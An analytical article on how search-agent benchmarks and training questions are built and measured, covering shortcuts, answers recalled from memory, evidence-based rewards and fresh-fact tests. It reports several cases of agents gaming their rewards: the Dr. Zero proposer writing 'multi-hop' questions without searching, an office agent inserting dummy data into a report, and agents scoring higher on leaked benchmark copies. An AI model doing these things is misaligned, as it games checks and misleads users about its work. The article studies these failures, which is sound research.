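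The answer-before-evidence rate misses intermediate entities that the model recalls and anything it doesn't write down. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a broader measure that traces whether the key information in each query came from the model or from earlier results. On BrowseComp-Plus, it found that most of this information came from the model's memory.

### Long searches that find the answer early

OpenSeeker, a public set of 11,700 training questions with trajectories, shows why it is not enough to consider how much work a question takes to solve. In *OpenSeeker*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent shortcuts by replacing names with vaguer descriptions, because agents searched for specific keywords. They also discarded any question that a strong model could answer without tools, and kept only those it could answer when given the source material, to ensure that they were solvable.

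Du and colleagues judged difficulty by the number of tool calls and the length of the trajectories. The same model averaged 46.35 tool calls on their Chinese questions and 26.98 on BrowseComp-ZH, and they concluded that their questions were harder. Their English questions, which make up almost nine-tenths of the set, were about as demanding as BrowseComp.

Deng and colleagues ran an agent on OpenSeeker questions and also found long searches, averaging 50.2 calls in successful trajectories. But the correct answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average. In 20.0% of the successful trajectories, the model named the answer before it appeared in any result.

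The two averages are in different units, which exaggerates the gap. An agent may make several calls per round, so 50.2 calls could be far fewer than 50 rounds. If this agent made two calls per round, its runs lasted about 25 rounds, and the answer still appeared in the first tenth of the run. Answers from memory don't explain why the average is so early. Even if all of them came at round 0, the average for the rest would be only about 3.1.

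A possible reason is that Du and colleagues started from one web page, made its central subject the answer, and collected clues from pages it linked to directly. An agent that identifies any of the linked subjects may be only a step away from the answer, even though the full question has many clues. The 20.0% rate is also less surprising because the test without tools removes questions that one particular model can answer outright, while the indicator also counts cases where a different model guesses correctly after reading a few search results.

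The agent's searches after the answer appeared are harder to judge. It may have been checking the remaining clues, which is good practice, or it may have missed the answer. Long runs of this kind are common in other data. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, followed six agents through the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, using human labels that show which documents contain the evidence. They found that useful documents tended to appear early and that most later searches added nothing new. They estimate that each agent would have kept 86% to 92% of its correct answers if it had stopped after 20 searches.

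But Liu and colleagues also found that agents usually stopped soon after they had gathered the evidence for a correct answer. Long, unproductive searches came mainly from runs that ended in a wrong answer. The OpenSeeker figures cover only correct runs, so the delay between when the answer first appears and when the search ends is unusual by comparison. This fits the idea that the answer often first appears as just one name among others, and the agent needs many more searches to confirm it.

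The number of searches in their study also depended heavily on the agent. On the same questions, GLM 5.1 made a median of 14 searches and answered 74.1% correctly, while gpt-oss-120b made 33 and answered 38.0%. A high average search count may mean that the questions are hard or that the agent searches inefficiently, so comparisons between datasets need to use the same agent.

### A comparison of seven datasets

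Deng and colleagues made such a comparison in the first version of their paper. They gave one agent 200 randomly chosen questions from each of seven datasets, including their own, FORT, with the same search budget. All figures are averages over successful runs.

| Dataset | Answer hit time | Solving cost (calls) | Answer-before-evidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.2% |
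| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.0% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.7% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 11.0% |

DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K questions take almost the same number of calls to solve, but the answer appears more than four times as late in DeepDive. Judged by calls alone, the two would seem equally demanding. In DeepResearch-9K, the model often named the answer before finding evidence for it, which accounts for at least part of the difference. InfoSeek's early answers must have another cause, because the model did this in only 2.0% of cases. Its questions may contain keyword shortcuts, or they may just be short.

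FORT has the highest solving cost and the latest answers by a wide margin. But InfoSeek, MiroVerse-Voyager and DeepDive have lower rates of answers from memory. FORT's lead over DeepDive is also less clear after accounting for search length, because dividing average hit time by average solving cost puts the answer about a third of the way through the search in both datasets.

Deng and colleagues also had an advantage in this comparison. While building FORT, they ran a search agent on each draft question and revised the drafts it solved with too little effort. FORT's questions therefore take a lot of effort to solve partly because they were selected on that measure. The result would be more convincing if another team reproduced it with a different agent.

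Hit times change with the set-up. OpenSeeker's was 9.3 in this comparison and 2.5 in the later one. For questions built with the full FORT method, the average was 46.5 in a test in the paper's earlier version and 16.1 in a separate test in the later version. The agent solved 29.0% of the questions in the earlier test and 64.2% in the later one, and a more capable agent would probably reach answers sooner. The later version also counts rounds, which can each include several calls, while the earlier one counted search steps. The order of the datasets within one table is therefore more informative than any single figure.

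The first version also examines 200 successful FORT trajectories, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to match each clue to the searches and pages that dealt with it. The evidence was well spread out, with about nine separate sources for every ten clues. But 40.2% of the clues led to searches that left only one or two plausible candidates, so distinctive clues remained common even in a dataset designed to avoid them. The chain of dependent searches that used the most calls before the answer appeared took 5.9 calls on average, out of a total of 139.6. The agent spent most of its effort on other work, such as failed queries, separate clues and checking. GPT-5.5 made all of these judgments, and people might have classified some clues differently.

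Measuring only successful runs also affects the comparison. Some restriction is unavoidable, because a run that never reaches the answer has no hit time, but it excludes a different proportion of each dataset. If the agent solved 29% of the FORT questions in the seven-dataset comparison, as it did in the separate test, the FORT row is based on about 58 runs, and a rate of 11.0% amounts to six or seven of them. The successful runs probably came from the easier FORT questions, which would make the dataset look less demanding than it is. The answer-before-evidence rate is probably higher among successful runs than among all runs, because a correct guess from memory makes a run more likely to succeed.

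## What agents learn from training questions that contain shortcuts

Developers use datasets like the seven compared above to train search agents, often by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer. A simple calculation suggests that this reward can lead an agent to prefer shortcuts. The experimental evidence is less direct, because none of the results described here shows an agent searching for distinctive phrases more often as training continues. That this happens is an inference.

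### How a reward for the right answer can favour a shortcut

As an invented example, suppose an agent can approach a question in two ways. It can search for one distinctive phrase, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, or it can work through five steps that depend on each other, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. All five steps succeed in only 59% of attempts (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the phrase search averages 0.80 and the five steps average 0.59.

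Several of the agents below learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If the agent initially uses the phrase search in a fifth of its attempts, the average reward is about 0.63. A phrase search then earns about 0.17 more than average, and an attempt at the five steps earns about 0.04 less. Training therefore moves the agent toward the phrase search, even though it began by taking the five steps the question's writer intended in most attempts.

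MuSiQue makes the same comparison for test questions, where skipping steps affects only the score, but in training it also affects what the agent practises. As the agent relies more on the phrase search, it attempts the five steps less often and has less opportunity to get better at them. It would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to earn as much reward from the five steps as from the phrase search.

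An agent could also search for the phrase first and work through the steps only if that fails. If it could always tell when the phrase search had failed, it would answer about 92% of such questions correctly and still get some practice working through the steps. The effect of shortcuts also depends on how many training questions contain one and how often the agent finds it, because the agent learns only from routes it tries.

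When the reward depends only on the answer, an agent gets the same credit for a correct answer however it got there. Likewise, a failed attempt that found useful evidence gets no more credit than one that made no progress, as Peng, Chen and colleagues point out in *PrimeSeeker* (2026). So an agent that completes four of five steps but gets the last one wrong isn't encouraged to repeat the first four.

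*Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a paper on rewards for search agents, says that rewarding agents only for the outcome often leads them to exploit shortcuts and make things up. Deng and colleagues are more cautious, saying that shortcuts may limit what a question can teach an agent about long searches.

### A question writer that stopped searching

The clearest measurements of a reward encouraging the wrong behavior come from the question writer in Dr. Zero, a system from early 2026 in which two copies of a language model train each other. One copy, the proposer, writes questions, and the other, the solver, searches for the answers. The proposer starts with a Wikipedia passage and a requested number of hops. It is supposed to search for more passages and combine them into a question, and it earns a reward for questions that the solver has difficulty answering.

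*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran Dr. Zero with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Each run produced 33,923 questions, about 20,000 of them labeled as having two or more hops.

| Questions labelled multi-hop | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 20,201 | 20,321 |
| Proposer made no search | 99.995% | 84.73% |
| Answer is in the starting passage | 96.4% | 83.9% |

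The smaller model ran a search for only one of its 20,201 multi-hop questions. Qwen3-4B searched more often, but less often when the system asked for a longer chain. It ran no search for 79% of the two-hop questions and about 90% of the three-hop and four-hop ones. One "four-hop" question asks which beach an Australian battalion first landed on during the Allied invasion of Lae. The answer, Red Beach, is in the starting passage.

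A starting passage that contains the answer may still not be enough, because a solver might need another page to pick the right name from it. Qian and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-4o limited material for 100 multi-hop questions from each of three systems and checked whether it still found the answers. The first system was Dr. Zero. The second was their own, Dr. Free, which builds questions from chains of linked entities in a database and uses a different reward. The third combines the same chains with Dr. Zero's reward for difficulty.

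| Material given to GPT-4o | Dr. Zero | Entity chains, difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| The starting passage | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| The top three passages from one search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
| Each passage in the chain, one at a time | 88% | 51% | 5% |

The third row is the closest to a keyword shortcut. For about two-thirds of Dr. Zero's supposedly multi-hop questions, a single search based on the question returned enough information to answer it. The sample was 100 questions per system, so the true share could plausibly be between 55% and 74%.

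The reward for difficulty did not prevent this, because a question can be difficult for reasons other than the number of steps. The solver doesn't see the starting passage, and a small model may fail to find it or misread it. The 48% in the top row has a similar explanation. GPT-4o probably knows far more than a solver with three or four billion parameters, so it may remember an answer that the solver has to look for.

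Dr. Free replaces difficulty with a direct comparison. A fixed copy of the model reads the question with various sets of passages, and the program measures how probable the correct answer becomes each time. In symbols, the gain is

*g* = ℓ(all passages) − max ℓ(limited material),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) and the maximum covers the four kinds of limited material in the table. The proposer gets this part of its reward only if *g* is positive, so that the full chain helps more than any of the shortcuts. For one question, about the Macquarie River, *g* was 9.754 when the comparison left out the individual passages and −0.117 when it included them. One passage alone had supported the answer slightly better than the whole chain.

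Dr. Free's shortcut rates in the GPT-4o test are low partly because its reward targets the same four shortcuts that the test measures. The test also doesn't detect three-hop questions that need only two passages. GPT-4o never received the complete chain, so a question too garbled to answer would count as free of shortcuts. One of Dr. Free's published examples is the ungrammatical "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?"

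Qian and colleagues trained one solver on Dr. Free's questions and another on questions from the same chains with the difficulty reward. Averaged over four multi-hop tests, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the Dr. Free solver gave exactly the right answer 31.5% of the time and the other solver 26.7%. On three tests of single-step questions, the averages were 45.6% and 44.5%. One would expect a larger gain on multi-hop questions if shortcuts had deprived the second solver of practice in combining facts.

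The Dr. Free result in this comparison is the best of three training runs. Using the average of all three lowers its lead on the multi-hop tests from 4.8 points to 4.2. The two rewards may also have produced questions that differ in other ways, such as clarity. The experiment did not measure how often either solver took a shortcut, so the lower scores could come from a lack of practice rather than a learned habit of taking shortcuts.

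### HotpotQA against harder questions

In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared training on HotpotQA, where a model can answer many questions from one paragraph, with training on questions built to require long searches. To build the long-search questions, they followed paths of five to nine links through databases of connected entities, then had a language model blur details such as dates. They discarded any question that GPT-4o with basic search answered in any of four attempts.

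The team fine-tuned separate copies of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on example trajectories for each of the two kinds of question. They then took the better copy, the one trained on their own questions, and continued with reinforcement learning on one kind or the other. The reward required a correct final answer and correct formatting, with a small deduction for repeating similar queries. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the average number of tool calls.

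| Benchmark | No training | Fine-tuning on HotpotQA | Fine-tuning on DeepDive questions | DeepDive fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on HotpotQA | DeepDive fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on DeepDive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (266 questions) | 1.9 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 20.2 | 7.5 / 32.7 | 9.2 / 33.2 | 12.0 / 36.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 14.5 / 1.2 | 13.5 / 11.1 | 19.0 / 24.1 | 22.7 / 23.3 | 29.7 / 24.9 |
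| xbench-DeepSearch | 27.0 / 1.5 | 35.0 / 8.1 | 45.5 / 15.4 | 47.0 / 15.1 | 50.0 / 16.7 |
| SEAL-0 | 4.5 / 1.1 | 18.0 / 8.0 | 25.2 / 13.0 | 21.6 / 13.6 | 25.5 / 14.5 |

Reinforcement learning on HotpotQA raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and lowered it by 3.6 points on SEAL-0, while the number of tool calls hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on the DeepDive questions raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, by up to 10.7 points. Lu and colleagues report large gains in both accuracy and tool use, but tool use rose by at most 3.6 calls. The choice of questions affected tool use much more during fine-tuning, when the agent was copying complete searches.

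Some of the accuracy differences are also small. The two versions trained with reinforcement learning differ by 2.8 points on the BrowseComp subset, or about seven questions. The 7-point gap on BrowseComp-ZH, about 20 questions, is more convincing.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because HotpotQA questions are also shorter, easier and more likely to name the things they ask about. If the fine-tuned agent already answered most of them correctly, it would have learned little from them during GRPO. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so the agent learns nothing from a question when every attempt earns the same reward.

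The number of tool calls gives some reason to doubt that the agent learned to take shortcuts from HotpotQA. If it had, it would probably have searched less on BrowseComp, but its average rose slightly, from 32.7 calls to 33.2. It seems instead to have learned little from HotpotQA. Deng and colleagues also report gains from harder questions (5.3 to 18.9 points on BrowseComp in one set-up, after fine-tuning on FORT), but again, a gain in accuracy doesn't show why the agent improved.

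A fall in tool calls would not have been conclusive either. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had their agent attempt each question in the BrowseComp subset eight times. Choosing the most common answer gave 18.8% accuracy, while choosing the answer from the attempt with the fewest tool calls gave 24.8%. They suggest that the agent stops early when it has good evidence and keeps going when it is unsure. They also say that training on difficult questions made the agent search more than it needed to.

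### Skipped checks in office work

Agents skip steps in other kinds of work too. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations from supplied files. They define "shortcut behavior" as an agent's tendency to produce a plausible document before it has read, calculated or checked enough. In one task, the untrained model had to write a report on a materials test. It couldn't find the measurements it needed in a spreadsheet, so it used dummy data.

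The team first fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.5, then used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 more tasks. They tested each version on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks from OpenAI.

| Behaviour | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened or inspected the document after writing it | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
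| Wrote the document despite an unfixed error | 55% | 16% | 11% |

The top row shows percentages of the tasks in which the agent wrote a document, and the bottom row shows percentages of the errors that occurred while it was writing. A program counted both by matching patterns in the trajectories, so a glance at the finished file counts as a check even if the agent would have missed a mistake.

The untrained model already skipped these checks, so the experiment doesn't show that training teaches agents to skip them. The reinforcement learning stage scored only the finished document, yet the agent checked its work slightly more often afterwards. If anything, this is a counterexample to the simplest form of the argument about rewards, which is that scoring only the final output teaches agents to skip checks.

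This may be partly because the score for each task depended on about 15 criteria for content and format. A hasty document would probably fail several of them, whereas a search question has only one short answer to mark. Before training with the reward began, the agent had also learned from Claude's trajectories to check its work. When Pan and colleagues left the criteria out of the reward, the overall score fell only from 51.0% to 49.5%, but they don't report how often the agent trained this way checked its documents.

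### Rewarding evidence as well as the answer

PrimeSeeker, the method by Peng and colleagues, gives a search agent credit for the facts it establishes along the way. While building each question, the system also writes a list of facts that a successful search should establish. One question describes a 17th-century play in which a character forces two others into a temporary marriage ceremony, and asks on which island someone recorded such a ceremony in the late 1600s. The list has four items:

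1. The play is *The Witch*.
2. The ceremony in it is a handfasting.
3. Later Scottish tradition associated handfasting with temporary marriage.
4. An account from the late 17th century records the custom on the Isle of Skye.

The agent never sees the list of facts. After each attempt, another language model reads the trajectory and marks which facts the search results support. The agent can find the facts in any order. Search queries and unsupported claims don't count, so an agent that remembers *The Witch* gets no credit until it finds evidence for it.

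Each intermediate fact adds 0.1 to the reward. A fact that directly verifies the answer adds 0.2, but only if the agent's final answer is correct, and the total bonus can't exceed 0.5. If a correct answer is worth 1, an agent that establishes all four facts and answers correctly earns 1.5. An agent that finds the first three and then names the wrong island earns 0.3. An agent that goes straight to the account of Skye earns 1.2. If only the answer were rewarded, the three agents would earn 1, 0 and 1.

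The bonus reduces the advantage of a shortcut but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the invented example of the phrase search and the five steps, suppose that the first four steps establish intermediate facts, the last verifies the answer, and the phrase search accomplishes only that last step. Both approaches then receive almost exactly the same average reward, about 0.96, so training would favour neither.

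Peng and colleagues compared the two rewards by training the same fine-tuned agent on the same questions with each. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three attempts.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the answer only | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (200 questions) | 34.3 | 32.8 | 39.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (200 questions) | 40.8 | 47.5 | 42.3 |
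| xbench-DeepSearch, May 2025 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, October 2025 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| GAIA | 58.3 | 56.3 | 62.1 |

The agent trained with the reward for evidence did better than the agent rewarded for the answer alone on four of the five benchmarks, and worse on BrowseComp-ZH. The agent rewarded for the answer alone ended up worse than it started on three of the five. Training lasted only 64 updates of 16 questions each, so some of these differences may be noise. The improvement may also have little to do with shortcuts, because the extra reward lets the agent learn from failed attempts that found some of the facts.

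*Chaining the Evidence* similarly breaks each question into single-step checks. The agent passes these checks by naming the hidden entities, citing sources for them and connecting them to the answer. The paper reports that agents trained this way performed better and exploited shortcuts less than agents rewarded only for the answer.

An agent trained this way will still take a keyword shortcut when a question contains one. Peng and colleagues show the PrimeSeeker agent's run on a BrowseComp question about an episode of a 1990s television comedy. The clues include a wedding, characters who fall ill for the first time and think they are dying, and a filming mistake in which a character puts his feet in a pot of liquid but later has dry socks. The agent searched for *continuity error TV episode feet in pot dry socks*, and the top result was a page of filming mistakes from *3rd Rock from the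 Sun*. It opened the page to look for the episode's title, number, air date and plot. The text it got back included the title and number but not the air date or plot. The agent did not search further and gave the correct answer after six tool calls in total.

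## Tests on fresh facts: how much of a score comes from memory

People usually take a high BrowseComp score as a sign of skill at multi-step search. Score inflation is the part of the score that comes from something else, such as memory, a leaked answer or a keyword shortcut. It can be smaller than the number of questions where the agent took a shortcut, because the agent might have answered some of them anyway. Suppose an agent answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and takes a shortcut on 30 of those 90. If it could still answer 18 of the 30 without a shortcut, its score is inflated by 12 points rather than 30.

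Measuring how much a shortcut inflates an agent's score requires testing the same agent with and without the shortcut, on questions that are otherwise equally hard. In 2026, two teams tried to do this for memory by writing questions about events too recent to be in the models' training data.

### BrowseComp scores in 2026

BrowseComp leaves little room for further improvement. In October 2026, a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev listed six systems above 90%, led by these four:

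| System | Developer | Score | Date reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (four agents working in parallel) | OpenAI | 92.2% | July 9, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 91.5% | September 3, 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 91.2% | July 16, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 90.8% | July 24, 2026 |

Anthropic also reports 93.3% for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5, but the leaderboard ranks that model by its single-agent score of 88.0%.

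The developers reported these scores themselves. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 in August and measured 89.0% (95% range 86.2% to 91.3%), so Anthropic's figure is plausible. Scores also depend on the set-up. Qwen3.5-397B gets 78.6% with one way of shortening the record of its search and 69.0% with another.

### Answering without evidence

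Researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu built *LiveBrowseComp*, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. They first tested models without tools on existing benchmarks. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest BrowseComp score, 44.5%, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts was right. If only one of the four attempts was right on each of those questions, the model's average score would be about 11%.

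MiniMax M2.5 is also the smallest of the open models in the study, with 230 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and scored about half as high. If broad knowledge explained these scores, the larger model would probably have done better. MiniMax M2.5 may have scored higher because the team turned off DeepSeek's reasoning but not MiniMax's. It may also have seen BrowseComp questions in training, which would look the same as broad knowledge in a test without tools.

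A high score doesn't always require a very large model. Steel.dev lists AREX-2, a model with 27 billion parameters, at 84.0%, with a limit of 1,500 turns per question. A model of that size probably stores far less knowledge than the leading ones, so long searches may make up for some of the difference.

In a second experiment, LiveBrowseComp let six models search the BrowseComp-Plus collection after removing every document that supported the answer. The average score fell from 26.1% without any tools to 6.2% with this search. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses, and struggle when they find no confirmation.

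The instructions may account for some of the fall. Models without tools were told to make their best guess when uncertain, while models with tools were told to cross-check sources and answer once they had enough information. An agent would lose a point if it held back a correct guess that it couldn't confirm, although a user might prefer that behavior.

The agents also made poor use of the evidence they found. After a search returned a document that supported the answer, the four agents in this analysis used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. This may help explain why the answer appeared so long before the end of many OpenSeeker searches.

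### Questions about the previous 90 days

The LiveBrowseComp team collected recent records of news events, films, video games, security flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. They favored obscure ones, since models may quickly learn about famous events through updates. Filtering reduced about 459,000 news articles to about 1,000. The team also dropped facts that might soon change, such as a film's total earnings.

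Annotators then wrote questions that needed several sources and had one short answer. At least one clue in each question had to come from the previous 90 days, and the answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text or a simple rewording of it. To qualify, each annotator had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions.

One question asks for a film about diaspora and the search for home, whose director is also its lead actor. Two companies produced it. One is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

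Other people checked each question in three ways:

- They followed the writer's evidence to the answer. They also checked alternative answers that four models had proposed, with eight attempts per model.
- Three annotators tried to solve the question with web search. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the team discarded it.
- They looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they could replace all of them, the team discarded the question.

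The finished benchmark has 335 questions. A question can include a recent clue that the solver doesn't need. For example, one question asks for the year of a security flaw in an email marketing tool. The recent clue describes another flaw, disclosed in 2026, which helps identify the older one by its type and severity. Another clue is that attackers could exploit the older flaw through two PHP files with very similar names. A solver who found the older flaw from that clue could answer "2020" without identifying the 2026 flaw.

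### Lower scores and changed rankings

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp, so the recent facts kept models from answering from memory alone. The next table gives their scores with tools, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
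| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall as 25 to 40 points, but the differences in its results range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6.

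Answers recalled from memory don't seem to account for the whole fall in scores. Kimi K2.5 answered 19.7% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools in at least one of four attempts, but its score with tools fell 30.1 points on LiveBrowseComp. Even if it lost every answer it could recall, about 10 points would remain unexplained. The fall is larger than the score without tools for five of the six models with both figures, though only slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiniMax M2.5 could answer more than twice as many questions without tools as Kimi K2.5, but its score fell only 2.3 points more.

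Memory can also help indirectly. A model that can't recall the answer may still recall an intermediate entity, or recognize the right name in a list of search results. These effects could explain the remaining points, but the experiment doesn't measure them separately.

The team also argues that the changes in ranking show which models depended most on memory. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth place to seventh, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. (The Decoder's account ranks DeepSeek v3.2 first, but it came second even among the open models.) The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With only 11 models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

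Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2. The correlation, recalculated from the table, is about 0.77 for all 11 models and about 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. The model's BrowseComp score may also come from a different set-up. The team says it used the same agent program for every model, but DeepSeek v3.2's scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH are identical to those DeepSeek had published. Seed 2.0's BrowseComp score also matches its developer's figure.

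Agents also searched for longer on LiveBrowseComp. On BrowseComp, they finished a noticeable group of questions in very few turns, but this group largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. The team thinks that in the short runs the agent already suspected the answer and only confirmed it. But a keyword shortcut would also produce a short run.

### What the human comparison can rule out

LiveBrowseComp concludes that the models' scores fell because memory no longer helped them, not because the new questions were harder. To compare difficulty, the paper had a separate group of people try questions from both benchmarks with web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar amounts of time.

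This is good evidence against a large difference in difficulty for people, but it's unclear how precise it is because the paper doesn't report how many questions people attempted. If they attempted 100 from each benchmark, for example, the true difference could be as large as about 13 points in either direction.

The comparison also gives little evidence about how hard the questions that people failed to solve are, and these made up about 70% of each set. GPT 5.4 answered 72.1% of BrowseComp correctly. If people would solve about 30% of the whole benchmark, at least 42 of GPT 5.4's percentage points come from questions that they wouldn't solve. Those questions could be easier than the unsolved ones in LiveBrowseComp without changing the human results.

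Agents may also have advantages on BrowseComp that don't come from memory and that people don't share. An agent may find a leaked BrowseComp answer during a search. Developers have also had more than a year to train agents on questions written in BrowseComp's style. Neither advantage would carry over fully to a new benchmark with different subjects.

Recent pages may also be harder for an agent's tools to find or read. All the agents used the same search service, and the team acknowledges that scores may partly reflect which pages that service covers. A stronger test would compare questions about recent facts with questions about equally obscure facts from several years earlier, using the same writers, subjects and search tools for both.

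### EvoBrowseComp: fresh questions without human writers

Writing and checking questions by hand is expensive, and LiveBrowseComp's questions will lose their freshness as new models learn about 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, automated the process so that they could replace the questions every year. They began with about 50,000 people, organizations, events and other subjects from recent web pages, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 in three roles:

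- A synthesis agent searches the web, collects evidence and writes a question in deliberately vague terms. The answer must depend on a fact from 2026, but some of the other clues can be older.
- A filtering agent checks recent facts against other sources. It also removes older facts that it judges to be too well known.
- A guidance agent turns the question into a graph of connected facts, looks for faults and tells the synthesis agent what to change.

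The graph uses three operations. Projection follows a relation, such as going from the Turing Award to its winners. Intersection keeps what two sets share, such as winners who are women. Complement takes everything outside a set, such as people who have never won. A program then looks for parts of the graph unconnected to the rest, which make the question longer but no harder, and for paths that reach the answer while skipping other steps. The agents revise each question at least five times, until it has at least five links and the program finds neither fault.

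This check can find only shortcuts that appear in the graph. If a newspaper profile combines three of the facts, or a clue contains a phrase that leads straight to the answer, the graph may not show the shortcut. To prevent this, the team instructed the synthesis agent to word its clues so that a single search would not be enough, but did not measure how often this worked.

Six models then attempted every question three times. The team discarded a question if all six models could answer it, or if more than 80% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, which suggested that the question had a second solution. The final set has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Reviewers checked 400 of these and found that 87.8% passed every check on the evidence, wording and answer, so about one in eight may have a fault. In a separate test, people tried some of the questions and solved 22% of them within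 two hours.

The results below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | With tools, English | With tools, Chinese | Without tools, English | Without tools, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.2 | 38.3 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8 | 36.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 34.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 39.2 | 30.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
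| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.5 | 15.0 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

The scores without tools are low but not always negligible. Claude Opus 4.8 came out in late May 2026 and may have learned some facts from earlier that year. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025, so it can't have learned the 2026 facts in training, yet it answered 10.3% of the Chinese questions correctly. Some answers must therefore be guessable. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions, and may have tended to choose answers it would consider likely.

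Wang and colleagues compare three models' English scores with their BrowseComp scores and find drops of 28.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 22.8 for GLM-5 and 27.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. Most models dropped by similar amounts on LiveBrowseComp, but DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped by only 13.8 points there. Its apparent strength on fresh questions did not appear on the second benchmark.

The comparison has a serious weakness. The BrowseComp scores come from the developers' own reports, while the new tests stopped each agent after 40 tool calls, a limit many agents reached. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its highest reasoning setting reached the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it reached the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. An agent that needs long searches could therefore lose many points even if it never relied on memory.

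The screening that removed the easiest questions also used all three models, which lowered their scores somewhat. The low scores without tools suggest that the questions limit recall, but the drops in score from BrowseComp are weaker evidence of how much memory inflates a score.

### Retrieving a published answer

Fresh questions also reduce leakage, since nobody has had time to copy them. Older benchmarks lack this protection. Besides the leaked copies of Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, Han and colleagues at Scale AI found that the Perplexity agents retrieved copies of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when answering 1.9% to 4.2% of its questions.

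On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored more than 10 points higher on questions where it had retrieved a leaked copy than on the rest, and another scored about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, two agents answered all of the questions with leaked copies correctly, but they also got about 93% of the others right. On GPQA, agents did no better on the questions with leaked copies. When the team blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the same questions fell by about 15%, which suggests that the copies did help and that the higher scores weren't only due to easier questions.

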